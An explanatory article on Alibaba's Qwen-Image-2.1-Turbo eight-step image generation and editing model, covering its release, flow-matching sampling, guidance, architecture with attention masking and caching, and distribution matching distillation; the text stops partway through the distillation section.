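# Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, Alibaba's eight-step model for generating and editing images

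## What is Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo?

Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo is an AI model that makes images from written descriptions and edits existing images on instruction. Qwen, the AI team at the Chinese company Alibaba, released it in October 2026 as a faster version of Qwen-Image-2.1, which had come out the month before. Both have an image generator with 7 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Both turn random noise into a picture through a series of corrections called denoising steps. Qwen-Image-2.1, the base model, takes 40 steps by default, while Turbo takes 8.

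### The release

Qwen published Turbo's weights (the files that hold its parameters) on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware under a licence labelled "qwen-research". gen-ai.news' *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-Step 7B Image Model* (2026) reported the release on 9 October and also mentioned a hosted version that runs on Alibaba's servers.

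The hosted service was formally announced on 11 October. 杨 (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro 和 Turbo API 上线千问 AI 平台* on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reported that Alibaba's Qwen AI platform had opened APIs for Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro and Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo. An API lets a developer's program send in a prompt and get an image back. 钛媒体's *Qwen-Image-2.1Pro和Turbo API上线千问AI平台*, a brief item from the business outlet TMTPost, reported the same news. For the release of Turbo's weights, 9 October is the better date because the download was already in the news that day, although both outlets wrote that the weights opened at the same time as the APIs.

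Pro and Turbo are different products. The platform presents them as two models that developers can test and choose between. The announcement offers weights for Turbo but not Pro, and gives the size, step count and resolution only for Turbo. It also doesn't explain how Pro relates to the base model, so results for "Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro" may not apply to either downloadable model.

杨 reported that Qwen-Image-2.1 accepts up to ten reference images and lets a user mark the area to change by circling it, painting over it or supplying a separate mask. Qwen also worked on keeping people's faces recognisable and products' lettering and texture intact during edits. Turbo generates and edits at "2K" resolution. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running AI models locally, says in its guide *Qwen-Image-2.1* that for the base model this means 2048 × 2048 pixels for a square image and 2752 × 1536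 for a widescreen one.

Qwen did not release its image models in the order of their version numbers. It launched the first Qwen-Image in August 2025 with 20 billion parameters, and the programmer Simon Willison described a 54-gigabyte download under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Qwen-Image-2.0 followed in February 2026 with 7 billion parameters, but it launched without weights and was available only through an invitation-only API and a free demo, as The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy...* reported. Qwen-Image-3.0 came on 21 July 2026. Neither 每日经济新闻's *阿里千问发布Qwen-Image-3.0* (2026) nor 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问发布图像生成模型Qwen-Image-3.0* (2026) gave its size or mentioned weights, and the second reported another invitation-only API. Qwen-Image-2.1 came out after 3.0, in September. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing*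 (2026) reported a 7-billion-parameter generator with weights on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site. Turbo followed about three weeks later.

### From a prompt to a picture

Models of this kind use three networks. In the earlier 7-billion-parameter model, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), an encoder reads the request, a denoising network produces the image in a compressed form, and an autoencoder converts between that form and pixels.

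The encoder runs first. It is a language model that also accepts images, and it turns the prompt into a long list of numbers that represent the prompt's meaning. Qwen-Image-2.1 uses Qwen3-VL as its encoder, which has 8 billion parameters according to Unsloth. That makes the encoder larger than the generator, whose 7 billion parameters are the model's advertised size. For an edit, the encoder receives the original image along with the instruction.

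The model denoises a latent, a compressed version of the image, rather than the pixels themselves. A 2048 × 2048 image has about 4.2 million pixels, each with three colour values, and a large network working on them directly would have to process them all at every step. A network called the variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image. The VAE in Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side by a factor of 16, so the same image becomes a 128 × 128 grid of 16,384 positions, each holding a short list of numbers in place of a patch of pixels.

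Generation starts with a latent full of random numbers, called noise. A "seed", which the user can choose, determines the numbers, so two runs with the same seed start from the same noise. Unsloth advises users to keep the same seed when comparing settings, because changing the seed would also change the picture.

Next, the denoising network removes the noise from the latent in steps. The network is a diffusion transformer, related to the networks behind chatbots, and it treats the latent as a sequence of tokens. At each step it receives the noisy latent, the encoder's representation of the prompt and a number that indicates how much noise is left. It outputs a direction in which to move every number in the latent. The software moves the latent some way in that direction and runs the network again. The broad layout tends to emerge in the early steps, while the latent is still mostly noise,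 and the fine texture in the late ones. After the last step, the VAE's decoder turns the clean latent into pixels.

The encoder and decoder each run once per image, while the denoising network runs at every step. Cutting the number of steps from 40 to 8 therefore shortens only the denoising.

### Flow matching

Training has to teach the network which direction to give. The usual method in recent image models is flow matching, and it begins with finished pictures. Take the clean latent of a real image, x_0, and a grid of random noise of the same shape, and mix the two:

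x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·noise

The number t sets the proportions. At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. (Some papers count in the opposite direction.) As t rises from 0 to 1, the mixture travels in a straight line from the image to the noise, at a constant rate:

velocity = noise − x_0

The network learns to predict this velocity. In each round of training, the software picks an image, some noise and a random value of t. It gives the network the mixture x_t, the value of t and the image's caption, but not the clean image or the noise separately. The network estimates the velocity, v, and the software adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared difference between v and the true value, noise − x_0.

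Generation runs along the line in the other direction. To get from a noise level t down to a lower level s, the software computes

x_s = x_t − (t − s)·v

and that is one denoising step. Mathematicians know the rule as Euler's method: find the direction at the present point, go straight for a while, then find the direction again.

A latent with a single number is enough to check the arithmetic. If the clean value is 2 and the noise is −1, the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. At t = 0.9, the mixture is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.7. A step down to s = 0.75 gives −0.7 − 0.15 × (−3) = −0.25. The mixing formula gives the same value at 0.75, 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.25.

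In this toy case, one step would have been enough. If we start from pure noise at −1 and go straight to s = 0, the rule gives −1 − 1 × (−3) = 2, which is exactly the clean value. So why would a model take 40 steps?

The network does not have the true velocity and must estimate it from the mixture, which many different pairs of image and noise could have produced. Because training penalises squared error, the network learns the average velocity over all those pairs. At t = 1 the mixture is pure noise and contains no information about the image, so the estimate can depend only on the prompt. A single jump from there would land on the average of all the pictures that suit the prompt. For the prompt "a fox", that would be a blurred average of many foxes in different poses and places.

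A short step commits the model to much less and leaves the latent slightly less random than before. Fewer pictures are then compatible with the latent, so the next prediction can be more definite. The predictions therefore change direction along the way. Each line in training was straight, but the path the model follows in generation bends, and the software approximates it with straight pieces. The approximation is close with 40 pieces, but 8 pieces cut across the bends, and an ordinary model's images then tend to lose sharpness and coherence.

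That is why Turbo is a separate set of weights, not just the base model set to run fewer steps. gen-ai.news attributed the change to step distillation, in which a student model learns to produce in a few steps what its teacher produces in many, but it cited no statement from Qwen.

The steps need not be equal in size. ComfyUI Wiki's *Nvidia Qwen-Image-Flash* (2026) gives the schedule for a four-step model that Nvidia made from the original 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image. Its noise levels are 1.0, 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.0. They come from five evenly spaced levels (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0) through an adjustment called "shift", set to 3 here, which replaces each level t with 3t / (1 + 2t). The adjustment makes the steps smaller at the noisy end, so the first three lower the noise level from 1.0 to 0.5 and the last lowers it from 0.5 to 0.

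At time t, the network's prediction v implies a guess at the finished latent, x_t − t·v. A step from t to s moves the latent a fraction (t − s)/t of the way towards that guess. For Nvidia's schedule, the fractions are 10%, 17%, 33% and 100%. The early guesses are poor, and the early steps move the latent only a little way towards them.

A few-step model can depend heavily on its schedule. *Qwen Image Flash bf16*, the page for a converted copy of Nvidia's model, warns that a different kind of schedule degrades the output, because the model was trained only on the noise levels in its own schedule. The base model is less sensitive to the schedule, and people run it with quite different numbers of steps.

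### Guidance, and why a step is not always one pass

Researchers often compare the compute that image models use by counting forward passes instead of steps. A forward pass is one run of the denoising network, and papers list the total as the "number of function evaluations", or NFE. Euler's method takes one pass per step. Some other methods evaluate the velocity twice per step to follow bends in the denoising path more closely, but a second pass is more often due to classifier-free guidance.

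Guidance exists because a model that simply follows its own predictions often pays too little attention to the prompt. The remedy is to run the network twice on the same noisy latent, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and to exaggerate the difference between the two answers:

v = v_empty + w·(v_prompt − v_empty)

The guidance scale w sets the amount of exaggeration. If w is 1, the two v_empty terms cancel, leaving only the ordinary prediction with the prompt, so the software can skip the second run. If w is 6, the change that the prompt makes to the prediction is multiplied by six. Images then match the prompt more closely, but high values tend to make them less varied and can give them harsh, oversaturated colours. Many programs also accept a "negative prompt", a description of unwanted things that replaces the empty prompt, so the formula pushes the image away from them.

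The number of steps can differ from the number of times the denoising network runs, as in Unsloth's recommended settings for the base model. For Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library for image models, Unsloth's guide recommends 40 steps with guidance off. For stable-diffusion.cpp, a separate program, it recommends 20 steps with a guidance scale of 6.0. Each of those 20 steps needs two passes because guidance is on, so the network runs 40 times with either program. Since the guide also recommends 20 steps, 40 is a default, and gen-ai.news overstated it by writing that the base model "requires" 40.

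| Model and setting | Steps | Guidance | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 in Diffusers (Unsloth's settings) | 40 | off | 40 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 in stable-diffusion.cpp (Unsloth's settings) | 20 | 6.0 | 40 |
| Turbo, without guidance | 8 | off | 8 |
| Turbo, with guidance | 8 | on | 16 |
| Nvidia's Qwen-Image-Flash | 4 | off | 4 |

Turbo is usually described as a five-fold reduction, which is true of both steps and passes if both models run without guidance. If the base model runs 40 steps with guidance, it makes 80 passes, while an unguided Turbo would make 8, a tenth as many. The 20-step recipe has 2.5 times as many steps as Turbo but makes 40 passes, five times as many as an unguided Turbo would.

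Distillation can remove the need for the second pass, because the student can learn from images its teacher made with guidance on. Nvidia's four-step model works this way. According to *Qwen Image Flash bf16*, turning guidance on again "double-counts guidance the student already absorbed" and doubles the work in each step for no benefit.

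## What is inside the 7B model that Turbo shares with Qwen-Image-2.1?

According to 杨, Qwen built Turbo on the network design of Qwen-Image-2.1. The software for the two models fits this. Hugging Face's Diffusers library runs an image model through a "pipeline", a program that loads the component networks and calls them in order. Hugging Face added a pipeline for Qwen-Image-2.1 on 6 October, according to Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints the library's release notes. Turbo came out within a week, and Qwen tagged its download with the pipeline name QwenImage21Pipeline, so Turbo apparently needed no pipeline of its own.

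### What the 7 billion parameters include

The 7B figure covers only the denoising network, which Hugging Face's release notes call the "visual generation component". It excludes the 8-billion-parameter encoder and the VAE. In Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*, a compressed copy of the base model, the main file contains only the denoising network, so users have to get the encoder and the VAE separately.

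Unsloth's int8 version, which stores most parameters in one byte each, takes up 7.26 GB, about right for 7 billion parameters. The sample code on Turbo's download page loads the model in bfloat16, a format that uses two bytes per parameter. In that format, the denoising network takes up 14 GB and the encoder 16 GB, or about 30 GB in total, not counting the VAE. At two bytes per parameter, the first Qwen-Image's 20-billion-parameter denoising network accounted for 40 GB of the 54 GB that Willison described. The denoising network is now 65% smaller, but the full set of files is only about 45% smaller.

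A graphics card doesn't have to hold all of this at once. The encoder finishes before the denoising starts, so the software can move it to ordinary memory, which is called offloading. Unsloth estimates that offloading lets its FP8 version of the base model run with 6 GB of graphics memory. The FP8 file is 7.12 GB, so part of the denoising network must also be kept off the card, and the transfers may slow generation. Turbo's eight passes need the same parameters as forty would, so its shorter schedule doesn't reduce the memory needed.

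### The encoder

Qwen3-VL normally writes a text answer to a question or a picture. The image pipeline skips this step and passes the denoising network the vectors (lists of numbers) that Qwen3-VL computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt. Each vector depends on the surrounding words as well as the token itself, so "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings".

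Qwen kept the weights of the encoder, Qwen3-VL, frozen while training Qwen-Image-2.0, according to The Decoder, so the generator had to learn to use the encoder's vectors as they were. The frozen encoder keeps everything it learned from its much broader training on language and pictures, which helps with prompts that run to several paragraphs or mix languages. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* lists very long text, multilingual typography and instruction following among the weaknesses of existing models that the design addresses. The first Qwen-Image used an older encoder from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL, according to Modular, a company that makes software for running AI models.

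For an edit, the encoder receives the picture as well as the instruction. Given "make the cup on the left blue", Qwen3-VL can use the picture to identify which object should change, and the vectors for the instruction then include that information. The VAE supplies details such as the exact grain of the table or the small print on a label, which these vectors are much less suited to carrying.

### The denoising network

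The denoising network of Qwen-Image-2.1 is a transformer with 32 layers, or about 220 million parameters per layer. Its input is one long sequence containing the prompt and image tokens. Each layer has an attention part, where tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

Attention works with three vectors per token, called the query, the key and the value. To update token i, the network compares its query with the keys of the other tokens and takes a weighted average of their values:

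output_i = Σ_j a_ij · v_j, where a_ij is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the weights a_ij add up to 1. If the key of the prompt token "blue" matches the query of an image token in the middle of the cup, the value of "blue" gets a large weight, which adds information about the colour to that part of the image.

All 32 layers are single-stream, which means each uses one set of parameters for both text and image tokens. The first Qwen-Image had 60 dual-stream layers, according to Modular's documentation. A dual-stream layer has separate parameters for text and image tokens, and the two interact only in the attention step.

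Dual-stream layers can specialise, since text vectors and image latents have quite different origins. They need about twice as many parameters as single-stream layers of the same width, but each token passes through only the half for its own type. A token in the first Qwen-Image therefore went through at most about 10 billion of the 20 billion parameters, while a token in a single-stream model goes through nearly all of that model's parameters. The reduction from 20 billion to 7 billion probably saved much more memory than computation per token.

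The Decoder described two further changes that Qwen made to the single-stream network of Qwen-Image-2.0, both meant to stop the numbers inside the network from growing out of control. The older design multiplied the signal in each layer by a learned factor and then added a learned offset, and Qwen removed the offset. It also replaced the feed-forward part with a variant called SwiGLU, which computes two versions of a token's vector and uses one to scale the numbers in the other. Qwen-Image-2.1 probably inherited both changes, since its generator is the same size.

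### The VAE and the number of tokens

The VAE determines how much work the denoising network has to do, because it sets the size of the latent. It also limits the quality of the final picture. If the VAE cannot preserve a thin stroke in a small Chinese character, denoising cannot restore it. Developers test a VAE by compressing real photographs, decompressing them and comparing the results with the originals. The Decoder reported that the VAE of Qwen-Image-2.0 scored higher in such a test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, than competitors that compress less.

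Qwen-Image-2.1 may not shrink each side of an image by a factor of 16 as that VAE does, and the number of latent positions per token is also uncertain. Many diffusion transformers treat each 2 × 2 block of latent positions as one token. With 16-fold compression per side, such a token would cover 32 × 32 pixels, compared with 16 × 16 if each position were its own token.

A 2048 × 2048 image needs 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens with 32-pixel squares and 128 × 128 = 16,384 with 16-pixel squares. The base model's other standard sizes have nearly the same number of pixels, so they need nearly the same number of tokens.

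| Shape | Size in pixels | Tokens, if each covers 32 × 32 pixels | Tokens, if each covers 16 × 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2048 × 2048 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Landscape 4:3 | 2400 × 1792 | 4,200 | 16,800 |
| Photo 3:2 | 2528 × 1696 | 4,187 | 16,748 |
| Widescreen 16:9 | 2752 × 1536 | 4,128 | 16,512 |

Unsloth tells users to choose dimensions divisible by 32. Multiples of 16 would be enough if the squares were 16 pixels wide, so the advice supports the lower counts, but it doesn't prove them because software can require multiples of 32 for other reasons.

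Attention compares tokens in pairs, so this difference greatly affects how much it computes. Each layer has about 17 million pairs with 4,096 image tokens and about 268 million with 16,384.

### Mixed-granularity attention

In many image models, every token can attend to every other, meaning it can draw on the other token's value. Qwen-Image-2.1 restricts this with a mask, a table of which tokens may attend to which, and leaves forbidden pairs out of the weighted average. The scheme is called "mixed-granularity attention" because the mask works token by token for text and in larger chunks for images.

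Text tokens use causal masking, so each one can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In "a red cup", the token "red" can draw on "a" but not on "cup". Chatbots use the same rule because they write from left to right, when the later words do not exist yet.

In chunk-level masking, all the tokens of an image belong to the same chunk and can attend to one another in both directions. This suits images better than causal masking of single tokens, because the parts of a picture have no natural order, and a shadow on the left may depend on a lamp on the right. The causal order applies only between chunks, so an image can draw on what comes before it in the sequence but not on what comes after.

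Suppose that an edit has its sequence in this order: the original photo, the instruction, the new image. The mask then looks like this.

| Tokens being updated | Can attend to the photo? | Can attend to the instruction? | Can attend to the new image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photo | Yes, all of it | No | No |
| Instruction | Yes, all of it | Only the same and earlier tokens | No |
| New image | Yes, all of it | Yes, all of it | Yes, all of it |

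The column for the new image is the most important because it shows that neither the photo nor the instruction can attend to the new image. The new image starts as noise and changes at every denoising step, but the photo and the instruction stay the same and are unaffected by those changes.

This lets the model store their keys and values in a KV cache. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token's own input. The instruction's input is the same at step 8 as at step 1, so its keys and values are too. Attention then mixes in information from other tokens, but the instruction receives it only from the photo and earlier words, which are also unchanged. The instruction therefore enters the second layer with the same vectors at every step, and the same is true of each later layer up to the 32nd.

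Without the mask, the instruction tokens would pick up information from the noisy image in the first layer. The noisy image changes at every step, so the tokens' keys and values would also change from the second layer on, and the software would have to compute the whole sequence again each time.

Caching requires more than the mask, because the denoising network also takes the remaining noise level as an input. Diffusion transformers commonly use this level to rescale tokens in every layer. If the rescaling also applied to the photo and the instruction, their keys would change from step to step despite the mask. A model with a cache has to leave those tokens out of the rescaling or give them a fixed noise level. Zero is a natural choice for a photo that contains no noise.

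With the cache, the software processes the photo and the instruction once and saves their keys and values from every layer. At each denoising step, it runs only the new image's tokens through the network, and these attend to the saved keys and values as well as their own. The result is the same as recomputing everything, apart from tiny rounding differences. Some other caching methods for image models reuse results from a previous step that are only approximately right for the next one, so they lose some quality in exchange for speed.

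Counting tokens gives a rough idea of the work avoided, assuming 4,096 tokens for the new image, 4,096 for each reference image and 300 for the prompt.

| Task | Steps | Tokens processed without a cache | Tokens processed with a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 8 | 35,168 | 33,068 |
| One reference image | 8 | 67,936 | 37,164 |
| Ten reference images | 8 | 362,848 | 74,028 |
| Ten reference images | 40 | 1,814,240 | 205,100 |

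The cache saves little processing for a short prompt but a lot for ten reference images. It also reduces the advantage of using fewer steps. With ten references and a cache, the 40-step model processes 2.8 times as many tokens as the 8-step model, instead of five times as many, because both process the references once. These token counts don't translate directly into running times, since the new image must still attend to all the stored tokens at every step.

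One drawback of this design is that the cache occupies memory for every stored token in all 32 layers, and classifier-free guidance requires another cache for the empty prompt. Another is that Qwen-Image-2.1 fixes its representation of the prompt before the first denoising step. A model without masks can change that representation as the picture takes shape, so that an ambiguous word gets a meaning that suits the emerging scene.

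### An edit from start to finish

For example, a user at a shop might supply a photo of a red teapot and type "Make the teapot blue and keep the label".

The software first gives the photo and the instruction to Qwen3-VL, which computes vectors for each. It also runs the photo through the VAE's encoder, which text-to-image requests don't need, to turn it into a latent. In Qwen-Image-2.0, this latent then replaces Qwen3-VL's vectors for the photo, while the instruction's vectors stay. The denoising network therefore gets the photo's fine detail from the VAE. Qwen3-VL's analysis of the photo reaches the network only indirectly, through the instruction's vectors, which Qwen3-VL computed with the photo in its input.

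Next, the denoising network processes the photo's latent and the instruction, and the software fills the cache. The software then creates a latent of pure noise for the new image, and Turbo runs eight denoising steps. At each step, a token in the teapot area can draw on the photo for the shape and highlights and on the instruction for the colour. A token in the label area can draw on the same part of the photo, and the instruction includes no change to the label. After the eighth step, the VAE's decoder produces the finished picture.

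The model starts the new image from noise rather than the photo, so it has to redraw everything, including the parts that should stay the same. An older editing method adds some noise to the original picture and then removes it. This keeps the layout almost automatically but works poorly for larger changes, such as turning a person around. Redrawing from noise allows such changes, but a face or a line of print may come out slightly different. Keeping faces and products consistent, which 杨 listed among the improvements in version 2.1, therefore takes deliberate training.

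### Reference images, marked areas and transparency

Each additional reference image goes through the same encoder and VAE and becomes another chunk in the sequence. A user can supply separate pictures of a person, a jacket and a street, and ask for the person wearing the jacket in that street. Qwen-Image-2.1 accepts up to ten reference images. At 4,096 tokens each, ten full-size references would add 40,960 tokens, ten times as many as the output image.

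The three ways of marking an area for editing probably reach the model in different ways. A circle or a brush stroke can be part of the picture itself, and the model then has to recognise it as a mark and leave it out of the result. A separate mask is a second image, typically white where the change belongs and black elsewhere. 杨 did not explain how the model uses either. Because the model redraws the whole picture, a mask may not keep everything outside it identical. An application can copy the original pixels back afterwards, but this may leave a visible seam if the new colours don't quite match the old ones.

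Transparent output uses a format called RGBA, which adds a fourth value, alpha, to the red, green and blue of each pixel. Alpha is 1 where the picture is opaque and 0 where it is fully transparent. When a designer places the picture on a background, the software calculates each colour as

result = alpha × foreground + (1 − alpha) × background

If a pale reflection in a glass has a brightness of 200 and an alpha of 0.25, and the dark background behind it has a brightness of 40, the resulting brightness is 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 40 = 80.

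Most image models produce only the three colour values, so users have to cut out the object afterwards. That works for a box but is hard for hair, smoke or glass, because the cut-out software has to estimate seven numbers for each pixel (three for the foreground colour, three for the background colour and one for alpha) from the three in the picture. Hugging Face's release notes describe the RGBA output of Qwen-Image-2.1 as native, meaning that the model generates the alpha values along with the colours.

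Turbo's model card demonstrates several of these abilities. It has instructions for text-to-image generation and editing, and examples of portraits, human poses and motion, transparent images, and typography and posters. The evidence that Turbo can work with multiple references and marked areas is less direct. 杨 credited both abilities to Qwen-Image-2.1, and credited Turbo by name with 2K generation and editing. Turbo can take the same inputs because it shares the architecture, but it may not handle them as well. Retraining for eight steps changed the parameters, and a student model may lose an ability that few of its training examples required.

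Software may not support everything the model can do. Unsloth's desktop application initially offered Qwen-Image-2.1 only for generating images from text, not for editing them. It also limits each side of an image to 2,048 pixels, which rules out the 2752 × 1536 widescreen size.

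## How can a 40-step model be trained to need only eight?

Qwen-Image-2.1 can run for eight steps without retraining, but its images are usually worse. Further ordinary training wouldn't fix this, because the problem comes from the length of the steps and appears even when the network's predictions are as good as possible.

### What goes wrong when the steps are long

An "image" made of a single number is enough to show the problem. Suppose that the clean value is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, and that the noise follows a standard bell curve centred on 0. The mixture at noise level t is x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·noise, as before. A perfectly trained network's guess at the clean value is the average of +1 and −1, weighted by how likely each is to have produced x_t. With bell-curve noise, that average has an exact formula:

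x̂ = tanh((1 − t)·x_t / t²)

The function tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches +1 for large positive inputs and −1 for large negative ones. A denoising step from t to s moves x_t a fraction (t − s)/t of the way towards x̂.

At t = 1, the formula gives a guess of 0 for any noise value. A single step from there goes all the way to that guess, so it always ends at 0. Like the blurred average fox, 0 is an average that never occurs in the data.

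With two equal steps, the first moves the starting noise value halfway to 0. At t = 0.5, the formula then gives tanh(0.5 × (noise/2) / 0.25), which simplifies to tanh(noise), and the second step ends at this value. A starting value of 0.5 therefore ends at 0.46. Only about one starting value in seven ends within 0.1 of +1 or −1.

| Starting noise | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
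| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With many steps, every positive starting value ends near +1 and every negative one near −1, so the two answers come up equally often, as they should.

The path curves in the four-step run from 0.5, where the value goes from 0.50 to 0.38, 0.31, 0.42 and then 1.00. It first moves towards the average of the two answers, then turns back once one of them becomes more likely. A straight line in the starting direction misses this turn.

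Eight steps are plenty for this toy problem because it involves only one decision, but a picture involves thousands, and the model makes them at different noise levels. It settles where the fox stands when noise is high and how its fur lies when noise is low. Eight ordinary steps are too long for at least some of these decisions, and when a step is too long, the result drifts towards an average.

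### Sampling schedules

Two sampling schedules (lists of noise levels) with the same number of steps can give very different results. If the two-step run above uses a middle level of s instead of 0.5, it ends at tanh((1 − s)·noise/s). For noise of 0.5, the result is 0.17 when s is 0.75 and 0.91 when s is 0.25.

The low middle level works best here because a single number stays ambiguous until most of the noise has gone. In a large image, however, the broad layout is settled while the noise level is still high. Neighbouring positions in a latent hold related information, and averaging over many of them cancels much of the noise (the average of 100 independent noise values is typically a tenth the size of one). The "shift" adjustment puts more of the steps at high noise levels, and some schedules increase the shift with the number of image tokens.

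Users of a distilled model sometimes have to supply its training schedule. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* gives an example for Qwen-Image-Lightning, a small add-on file that adjusts the original Qwen-Image so that it needs fewer steps. The original model comes with a schedule for ordinary sampling, so the sample code replaces it. The new schedule sets the shift to 3 at both 256 and 8,192 image tokens, so the shift doesn't vary with image size. The developers used the same value in distillation, according to a comment in the code.

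Turbo's users don't have to do this work, because its recommended eight-step schedule is saved with the model and Diffusers loads it together with the weights. The sample code on Qwen's download page passes in a prompt but no sampling settings. Programs that don't read the saved schedule may apply their own, which could make the results worse without producing an error message. Raising the step count to 40 probably won't make Turbo behave like the base model, because the extra steps would run the network at noise levels for which Qwen may never have trained it.

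The saved schedule is weak evidence of how Qwen trained Turbo, because models trained by quite different methods can use the same list of noise levels.

### Distribution matching distillation

Qwen has not named Turbo's training method. The best-documented method among closely related models is distribution matching distillation (DMD), which Tianwei Yin and colleagues published in 2024. *Qwen-Image-Flash* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by members of Alibaba's Qwen image group, applied DMD to Qwen-Image-2.0 to produce a four-step model. Nvidia has a different model with the same name.

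DMD starts from two copies of a trained many-step model, a teacher and a student. The teacher's parameters stay frozen, while the student's change until it can make good images in a few steps. The simplest student takes a single step, turning noise ε and a condition c into a finished latent, x_θ = G_θ(ε, c), where θ stands for the student's parameters. For text-to-image generation, c is the prompt; for editing, it also includes the source image, so the same procedure covers both tasks.

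DMD trains the student so that its images as a whole are distributed like the teacher's, with each kind of image turning up about as often. This is a looser requirement than the more obvious one of penalising every difference between the images the two make from the same noise. In the one-number example, a student that turns positive noise into −1 and negative noise into +1 would be perfect by this standard, even though its output differs from the teacher's for every starting noise.

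The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p_stu ‖ p_tea) = average over the student's images of log(p_stu / p_tea)

Here p_stu and p_tea are the probabilities that the student and teacher produce a given image. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and very large if the student often makes images that the teacher almost never makes. In the one-number example, the divergence would be infinite for a student that always returned 0, but only log 2, or 0.69, for one that always returned +1, even though that student had lost half the possible answers. The divergence therefore penalizes impossible images much more than missing ones, which is one reason few-step models can lose variety.

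Nobody can compute these probabilities for a real image model. Training needs only the direction in which to change the student, however, and that depends on a simpler quantity called the score:

s(x, t) = ∇_x log p_t(x)

In words, the score is the direction in which a small change to the noisy image x would raise its log-probability fastest, together with the steepness of the rise. For an image of one number, it is just the slope of the log-probability curve. A flow-matching network already contains this information. If v is its predicted velocity and x̂ = x_t − t·v is the finished latent that the prediction implies, then

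s(x_t, t) = ((1 − t)·x̂ − x_t) / t²

So the frozen teacher provides the score of its own distribution at the cost of one forward pass.

DMD also needs a score for the student's distribution. The student can't supply it, because it is trained to turn noise into images, not to estimate scores for noisy versions of them. DMD therefore adds a second score network, typically another copy of the teacher, and trains it by ordinary flow matching on the student's outputs instead of real images. This network learns to estimate what a noisy student image looked like before the noise was added.

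To compare the two scores, the software mixes a student image x_θ with fresh noise ξ at a random level t, giving x_t = (1 − t)·x_θ + t·ξ, and runs both networks on the mixture. The noise spreads out both distributions until they overlap. Without it, the teacher's distribution might give almost no probability to any of the student's images early in training, and the comparison would yield no usable direction.

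The gradient of the divergence at noise level t then works out as

∇_θ KL = average of (1 − t)·(∂x_θ/∂θ)ᵀ·(s_stu − s_tea)

The last bracket is the difference between the scores. The factor ∂x_θ/∂θ is how the student's image changes with each parameter, and (1 − t) appears because the image makes up only that share of the noisy mixture. Changing θ also changes the function p_stu itself, but this contribution averages to zero because probabilities add up to 1. Wu and colleagues leave out the factor (1 − t), which only changes how much each noise level counts.

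The formula becomes easier to read with the guesses in place of the scores. The two networks receive the same x_t, so that term cancels:

s_stu − s_tea = ((1 − t)/t²)·(x̂_stu − x̂_tea)

Training moves against the gradient, so each update shifts the student's image towards the teacher's guess and away from the second network's. The one-number example has three cases.

| What the student produces | Noise level t | Noisy value | Teacher's guess | Second network's guess | Direction of the update |
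|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Up |
| +1 in 90% of cases, −1 in 10% | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | Down |
| +1 and −1 equally often | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 | None |

In the top row, the student produces a value that isn't in the data, and at a low noise level the comparison pushes it towards the nearest real one. In the middle row, the student's outputs are valid but in the wrong proportions. A noisy value of 0 is equally likely to have come from either answer in the teacher's distribution, but in the student's it is more likely to have come from +1, so the update pushes downwards.

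The bottom row shows why the second network is necessary. Suppose the student has correctly produced +1, and a large negative noise value has turned it into −0.10. The teacher's guess is −0.20. Following the teacher alone would move a correct answer towards the middle, and the student would learn to produce averages again. The second network makes the same guess as the teacher, so the difference is zero and the student stays where it is.

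One round of training goes as follows.

1. The student generates images from fresh noise and a batch of prompts.
2. The software adds noise to these images and trains the second score network to predict the velocity. The student stays fixed.
3. The student generates another batch, and the software adds noise to it at random levels.
4. The teacher and the second network each make a prediction for every noisy image, and the software computes the difference.
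5. The software updates the student with that difference, while both score networks stay fixed.

The updates have to alternate because each change to the student makes the second network slightly out of date. If it falls too far behind, it describes images that the student no longer makes, and the difference pushes the student in the wrong direction. The factor (1 − t)/t², which weights the noise levels, is 12 at t = 0.25 but 0.12 at t = 0.9, so developers usually rescale the gradient to keep the low noise levels from dominating.

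A round takes fairly few forward passes, because the teacher only makes a prediction and doesn't run through 40 steps. But it needs a lot of memory. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the three networks would take up 42 GB in bfloat16, not counting the extra values that training stores for the two networks that change. Wu and colleagues found that standard DMD can also badly degrade a large image model or make its training collapse, depending on the training data and the choice of teacher.

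### Building guidance into the student

DMD needs only a small change to produce a student that can do without classifier-free guidance. In place of the teacher's ordinary score, the software uses the guided one:

s_guided = s_empty + w·(s_prompt − s_empty)

The teacher now needs two passes per comparison, but only during training.

Rearranging the formula shows what the student is learning from. The difference in the DMD gradient becomes

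s_stu − s_guided = (s_stu − s_prompt) − (w − 1)·(s_prompt − s_empty)

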